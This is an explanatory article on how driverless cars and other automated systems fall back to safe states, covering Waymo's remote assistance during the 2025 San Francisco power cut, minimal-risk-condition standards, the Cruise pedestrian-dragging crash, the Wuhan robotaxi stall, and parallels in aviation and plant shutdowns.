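On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Fortune (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile phone networks had also failed. Waymo, which had about 1,000 cars in the city, suspended its service that evening.

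Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they had worked in smaller outages. Its account doesn't mention the phone networks, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the delays.

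A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case. Two days after the outage, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

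Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Afterwards it began sending the fleet information about regional power outages so that the cars could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. It also promised better emergency procedures and updated training for firefighters and police.

### When the whole fleet asks at once

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how quickly such a backlog can form. If 70 assistants need 20 seconds per question, they can answer

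$$70 \times \frac{60}{20} = 210$$

questions a minute. If 800 cars each ask a question every two minutes, 400 arrive per minute, and the queue initially grows by 190 a minute.

The queue stops growing eventually, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send another request. Suppose each car drives for two minutes after an answer and then sends its next request. With 210 answers a minute for 800 cars, each car gets one every 3.8 minutes, so it waits 1.8 minutes each time. At any moment, about 380 of the 800 cars are waiting.

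On an ordinary day the same staff would seem more than sufficient. If 3,000 cars each requested help once an hour, an average of 50 requests would arrive per minute. If the requests were independent, chance alone would almost never push this above 80. But the cars run the same software, so a dark traffic light that makes one uncertain will make the others uncertain too. This is the same common-cause problem that affects redundant sensors, but here it overloads the staff, because the requests arrive together and staffing is based on the average day.

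An operator could double the staff to 140, which would raise capacity to 420 questions a minute but leave most of the staff idle on normal days. It could also put fewer cars on the road. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available. This works best before the rush, because cars already in traffic will still send questions.

Waymo chose to have its cars request confirmation less often. If information about the outage halved the requests in the example, 200 would arrive per minute, just within capacity. However, people would then check fewer of the cars' decisions. If confirmation prevented one mistake in 1,000 crossings, removing it at 7,000 dark signals would allow seven mistakes.

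### A wrong answer about a school bus

A remote assistant can answer promptly and still be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an empty Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended, so traffic in both directions had to stop. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

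The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Waymo had already recalled its cars in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses since the start of the school year (Reuters, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case on 25 March.

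In the January case, the car's first response was right. It was uncertain, so it stopped and requested advice. It could reject bad advice, but that ability didn't help, and often won't, because recognising a wrong answer takes a more reliable judgment than the assistant's, and the car requests advice when its own judgment is uncertain.

The car could still weigh the answer against its own estimate. Suppose it gives an 80% probability that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

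$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.02}{0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.98} \approx 7.5\%.$$

That risk is far too high when children may be crossing and waiting takes perhaps a minute. A second "No" from another assistant would lower it to about 1 in 600 if the two made their mistakes independently. The risk would fall less if both saw the same unclear picture.

### The dispute over remote staff

Waymo argues that remote assistance adds human judgement without making safety depend on a fast reply. Auditors from TÜV SÜD, a certification company, visited one of Waymo's centres in 2025 and confirmed that the programme follows industry best practice. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles. That figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the assistants contribute or how often they are wrong.

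Senator Edward J. Markey's report criticises the lack of any federal standard for remote assistance. It objects that about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence. It also finds that average delays range from about 100 to 300 milliseconds across the industry, and that each company decides for itself what delay is acceptable. In March 2026 Markey's office called on NHTSA to investigate, and the senator said he was working on a law to restrict the use of remote operators. Missy Cummings of George Mason University had already called for regulation after the power cut, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

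Delay seems a weak objection to using overseas staff for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second matters little when the whole exchange takes several seconds. The assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan. Knowledge of local traffic rules is a more serious concern, though a licence is only a rough measure of it.

The demand for data on how often cars ask for help is better justified. All seven companies refused to give Markey these figures. Waymo calls them trade secrets and says the raw number reveals little about its software, since the cars resolve most questions themselves. That may be true, but outsiders can't judge whether 70 assistants are enough without knowing how many questions arrive at the busiest times and how long the cars then wait.

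## Minimal-risk states and the hazards of stopping

If nobody answers a driverless car's request for help in time, or its sensors fail, the car usually stops and ends the trip. How safe this is depends on where the car stops, what manoeuvres it must make to get there and how long it stays.

### What the term means

SAE International's J3016, which also sets out the levels of driving automation, defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or an automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), uses the SAE definition. The minimal risk manoeuvre is what the automated system does to reach that condition. At level 3 a driver must take over when the car requests it, while at level 4 the automated system has to manage without one.

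Unlike emergency braking, a minimal-risk manoeuvre aims for the safest achievable stop rather than the quickest. It may break traffic rules, for example by ending in a traffic lane. Once it has begun, the automated system cannot return to normal driving by itself. A short wait within the operational design domain, such as for a change in the weather, doesn't count as a minimal-risk manoeuvre. If a failure disables the automated system, a separate vehicle function, which SAE calls a failure mitigation strategy, stops the vehicle.

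The ISO standard does not specify how a system should detect its failures and decide to begin the manoeuvre, because the industry has no general agreement on how to classify the triggers. Manufacturers who follow the standard still have to choose their own uncertainty thresholds.

The definition of a minimal risk condition did not always require the vehicle to stop. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary of automated driving, lists five versions. The first, from January 2020, covered any state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". Five months later the definition became a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk. A car driving slowly to the nearest depot might have met the first definition but doesn't meet the second. The new wording is less demanding about risk, though, because few stops minimise it but almost any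 stop reduces it compared with continuing to drive blind.

Standards also differ on who brings the vehicle into this state. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that SAE allows either a user or the automated system to do it, while ISO 21448 doesn't specify who does. ISO/TR 4804 describes the minimal risk manoeuvre as a transition between minimal risk conditions, so a car could stop in its lane first and move to a lay-by later.

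An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society proposes judging a stop by comparing two conditions. The "attainable" condition is the best that this automated system can reach with whatever still works. The "expected" condition is the best that a fully working automated system could reach in the same vehicle on the same road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both may be a stop in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may be unable to tell whether its path to the shoulder is clear. The attainable condition is then a stop in the lane, but the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, so the automated system has failed.

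Without this distinction, the definition of level 4 becomes circular. A system that can only stop in its own lane would always reach "its" minimal risk condition and would count as level 4 however poor its design. According to the essay, however, the boundary between the automated system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either.

A minimal-risk state can still be unacceptably risky. Suppose a car has three ways to stop, with a 3%, 2% and 1% chance of a crash. The third has the lowest risk, but a regulator might accept no more than 0.1%. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, say that remote staff may have to choose between leaving a car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk.

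### Choosing where to stop

The industry group behind the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) prefers parking outside the traffic lanes to stopping in them, and expects some vehicles to finish the trip despite a failure, perhaps more slowly or only on certain roads. ISO divides the stops further by how much steering they need. Together with BSI's examples, this gives a range of options:

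| Option | What must still work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue more slowly or on easier roads | Everything needed for driving | One of two power supplies fails |
| Stop on the shoulder | Steering, brakes, propulsion and a view of the lanes to be crossed | Minor sensor fault on a motorway |
| Stop in the lane while following it | Steering, brakes and lane detection | Sensors facing the next lane fail |
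| Stop straight ahead | Brakes | Steering fails |
| Halt immediately | Brakes | A slow city shuttle damages its forward lidar, or laser scanner |

The consortium also lists cases where stopping in the lane is the best or only choice, including a broken axle, a flooded road, several redundant sensors that contradict each other, and a swarm of insects that blinds many sensors at once. In stop-and-go traffic, a car running on its backup battery might run out of charge before reaching the side of the road. The consortium therefore wants vehicles to be able to make a controlled stop at all times, and to stay still afterwards without electrical power.

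Losing a sensor can make the preferred manoeuvre more dangerous. In *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System Under Multiple Conditions* (2026), researchers at Keio University worked out which information each combination of failures removes. A car that can't detect the next lane can still follow its own, but one that can't detect the lane markings has trouble both following its lane and changing lanes. Their method places virtual objects in areas the sensors no longer cover, and chooses how to stop based on time to collision and following time. It reduced collision risk in three simulated motorway scenarios. The researchers considered only sensors that deliver no data, so the tests don't cover a camera that keeps delivering misleading images.

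A simple calculation shows how the failed part and the location change the choice. Let $m$ be the additional probability of a crash while moving to the side. Let $r_L$ and $r_S$ be the probability per hour of being hit in the lane and at the side, and $T$ the expected time until somebody moves the car. For small probabilities, moving to the side is worthwhile if

$$m < (r_L - r_S)\,T.$$

Suppose that a car standing on a motorway has a 2% chance per hour of being hit in the lane and 0.1% on the shoulder, and that the figures for a city street are 0.1% and 0.02%. Changing lanes adds 0.01% if the side sensors work and 0.5% if they don't. These numbers are invented, but they show how far the answer can shift:

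| Location | Moving aside is worthwhile if the wait exceeds, with side sensors | Without side sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 19 seconds | 16 minutes |
| City street | 7.5 minutes | 6 hours 15 minutes |

On the motorway, a car without side sensors should therefore stop in its lane if a remote assistant can get it moving again within ten minutes, but should try to reach the shoulder if it has to wait for a tow truck. The formula counts only collisions, so it leaves out other harms, such as blocking an ambulance on a city street where the stopped car itself is in little danger.

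Because the best stop depends on so much, several researchers want a ranked list of acceptable end states instead of a single one. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues argue for this in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (2021). According to Kröger and Brettin, they judge a stop by how often it happens, how dangerous the position is and how quickly somebody resolves it. If a car stops $f$ times per million kilometres, its risk from stopping over that distance is about

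$$f\,(m + rT),$$

where $r$ is the hourly risk in the chosen position. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by making the car more reliable, by choosing better places to stop or by sending help sooner. A monitor with many false alarms increases $f$, so even a very cautious threshold can make the vehicle more dangerous overall.

Kröger and Brettin compiled nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre and worked through five of them with small groups of experts. They suggest that a car should perhaps not drive where its only possible stop would be unacceptable, even if it can drive there well. This applies the idea of recovery sets to roads. A strict version would exclude long tunnels and bridges without a shoulder.

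They also found that most research covers only the period until the car has stopped, although moving it again is also risky. If a remote operator is moving the car to the shoulder, the connection may fail on the way. Other drivers have got used to the car being stationary and don't expect it to move. On a motorway, a repaired car on the shoulder has to accelerate into fast traffic, so waiting there for a tow truck may be safer.

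### The rules in late 2026

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the system drives on motorways and the driver must be ready to take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre after ten seconds at the earliest, or immediately after a severe failure. The basic manoeuvre is a controlled stop in the current lane, with braking normally limited to 4 m/s², though the rule allows harder braking in an emergency. Since 2023 the regulation has permitted speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes, which make a stop on the shoulder possible. Braking to a stop from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² takes nine seconds and 163 metres.

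The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026, covers driverless vehicles in the EU. It lets a vehicle leave its minimal risk condition only after the vehicle's own checks, a person on board, a remote operator, or some combination of these has confirmed that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin point out that the regulation gives no procedure for a vehicle whose fault persists and leaves the instructions to the manufacturer's manual.

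In Germany, a remote supervisor checks the car's proposed manoeuvres and can suggest another if the car requests it. A German ordinance requires the immediate removal of a vehicle whose minimal-risk state endangers road safety or the flow of traffic. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) calls this contradictory because every such state leaves some risk. Taken literally, the ordinance would require the removal of every stopped car. It makes more sense as a rule against long obstructions, but it doesn't define how much danger justifies removal.

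The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them do.

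The new rules use the term "mitigated" risk condition, which is weaker than "minimal", and do not specify the end state. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed explanation that the vehicle should stop fully with its parking brake on. It could stop in the lane, on the shoulder, after a motorway exit or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and on what the system can do. The Stanford essay criticises the dependence on what the system can do, because it sets a lower standard for less capable systems.

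Manufacturers will have to report when a vehicle fails to reach a minimal-risk condition. But in an April 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE noted that the text doesn't require a report when a vehicle reaches that condition in an unsafe place, and doesn't define "unsafe place". A car that stops in the fast lane as its software intended could therefore count as a success in the statistics.

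China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the driver of a level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre that follows.

### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after some collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

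Cruise told NHTSA in its recall filing that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, which made the car pull out of traffic instead of staying put. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the crash for Cruise, found that a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The system briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary in such cases. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits.

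Pulling over is normally the better fallback, but choosing it requires knowing what the car has hit and where that person or object is now. Cruise's software made this decision using the same kind of perception it used for driving, when an unusual event had made that perception least reliable. A more cautious rule would include the possibility of someone under the car in $m$. On the city street in the example, even a 1% chance of that would outweigh the risk of standing in the lane for more than 12 hours.

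### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped across Wuhan, China. The traffic police began receiving calls at about 8:57 p.m., according to Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. Videos showed cars with flashing hazard lights on major roads and elevated highways. The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary cause and reported no injuries.

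The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a video in which a traffic officer put the number of stopped robotaxis at 100 or more. The doors opened, but some passengers didn't dare to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported waits of nearly two hours. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) includes the account of a passenger who saw a message promising staff within five minutes. Nobody had come after ten minutes, and when the passenger pressed the emergency button, an agent blamed a network fault.

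凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, estimates that 80 to 100 cars stopped and mentions several rear-end collisions. It says the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk strategy, but gives no source. Baidu had not published the cause when the cars returned to some outer districts in August.

If the article is right, the response was much worse than necessary. A car that loses its data link can still detect its surroundings, steer and brake, so it could usually drive to the side of the road or at least leave an elevated highway. In the Stanford essay's terms, cars that stopped in a lane with a clear way to the side did not reach the expected condition. The same article reports that China's new standard requires automated cars to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance with their on-board systems.

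The number of stopped cars also matters. At the invented motorway risk of 2% per hour, a single car stopped for an hour will probably not be hit, but a hundred would have two collisions between them on average. They also share the same recovery staff, which lengthens $T$ for all of them, and the traffic jams they cause slow the staff down further. A safety case that considers one stopped car at a time leaves out these effects.

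Waymo's cars have caused similar obstructions on a smaller scale, most visibly during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. In April 2023, several stopped in dense fog and blocked a residential street in the city. By that August, San Francisco's fire department had logged more than 50 incidents that year in which Waymo or Cruise cars interfered with its work. Police officers and firefighters have sometimes had to move a stopped Waymo car themselves. This takes them away from the emergency they came for, a harm that crash statistics don't measure.

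California responded with a law that took effect in July 2026. It lets emergency officials tell operators to keep their cars out of an area, and operators must direct the cars to comply within two minutes. The cars must also have a voice link through which officials at the scene can reach the company. These measures help only if the car can still move or someone at the company answers.

### Aircraft can't stop in the air

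An aeroplane cannot pull over as a car can, so its fallback has to end with a landing. A missed approach only delays that landing. If the problem was a brief loss of guidance, the crew can try again, and otherwise they divert to another airport. They can do this because international rules require the flight to carry enough fuel to reach an alternate airport, where one is needed, plus a reserve, which for a jet is enough for 30 minutes in a holding pattern. A twin-engine airliner must also stay close enough to a suitable airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine, unless the regulator has approved a longer time.

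Fallback manoeuvres carry risks of their own. In March 2016 the crew of a Flydubai Boeing 737 abandoned a second landing attempt at Rostov-on-Don in bad weather. During the climb they lost control, probably because the captain became disoriented, and all 62 people on board died. The decision to go around was reasonable, but the manoeuvre required precise flying from a tired crew at night.

Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, can land some smaller aeroplanes if the pilot can't fly. A passenger can activate it by pressing a button, or it can activate itself. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, and announces the emergency to air traffic control in a synthetic voice. After landing, it brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engines.

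Garmin confirmed the first complete use of Autoland in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the cabin suddenly lost pressure and the pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland activated automatically when the cabin pressure fell below a safe level. The pilots were conscious and could have switched it off, but they left it engaged because of the difficult conditions, including mountains and icing. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

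The synthetic voice had wrongly announced that the pilot was incapacitated. The error did little harm, because landing soon was the right response anyway and the pilots could still intervene. A car's fallback is more sensitive to such mistakes. Cruise's software had to identify the type of collision correctly, because pulling over and staying put had very different consequences.

One successful landing shows that an aircraft can carry out a much longer fallback than a car, from cruise to a stop on the runway, without a pilot, but it is little evidence of how often the system would fail. The aircraft's task is easier in some respects because controllers can clear the airspace and the runway, the terrain is in a database, and an airport is a known place to stop.

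### Shutting down a plant

Industrial plants can stop, but the process inside them may not stop with the controls. A nuclear reactor is the clearest example. Inserting the control rods ends the chain reaction within seconds, while the radioactive products of earlier fission continue to release heat. For a reactor that has run for $T_0$ seconds, a common approximation for this heat after $t$ seconds, as a share of full power, is

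$$0.062\left[t^{-0.2} - (t+T_0)^{-0.2}\right].$$

In a reactor that has run for a year, decay heat is about 6% of full thermal power one second after shutdown, 1% after an hour and 0.4% after a day. For a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts, that is 30 megawatts after an hour and 13 after a day, enough to melt the fuel if cooling fails.

When the earthquake struck Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically. The shutdown worked, but the reactors were safe only as long as the cooling pumps had power. The tsunami then flooded the plant and disabled most of its emergency power, so the cooling failed and the fuel in all three reactors melted.

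Chemical plants have a similar problem with reactions that produce heat. If a power failure stops the stirrer and the cooling pump, the material already in the vessel can keep reacting and heating up even with the feed valve closed. Some plants therefore keep a chemical ready to stop the reaction, or a tank into which they can drain the vessel.

A shutdown also quickly changes temperatures, pressures and liquid levels, which strains equipment and takes operators out of their routine. Restarting reverses these changes, often with some instruments outside their normal range. At BP's refinery in Texas City in March 2005, operators restarting a unit overfilled a distillation tower while a level indicator wrongly showed the liquid falling. The escaping fuel exploded and killed 15 people.

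Engineers therefore have to count the risk of needless shutdowns when they set a trip threshold. Suppose each shutdown and restart has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident, and a tighter threshold prevents one accident in 10,000 years of operation but adds two needless shutdowns a year. The tighter threshold then removes a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year and adds a risk of 2 in 10,000. For this reason, many plants first reduce output or hold the process at a stable intermediate point, and shut down completely only if that doesn't bring the readings back to normal.
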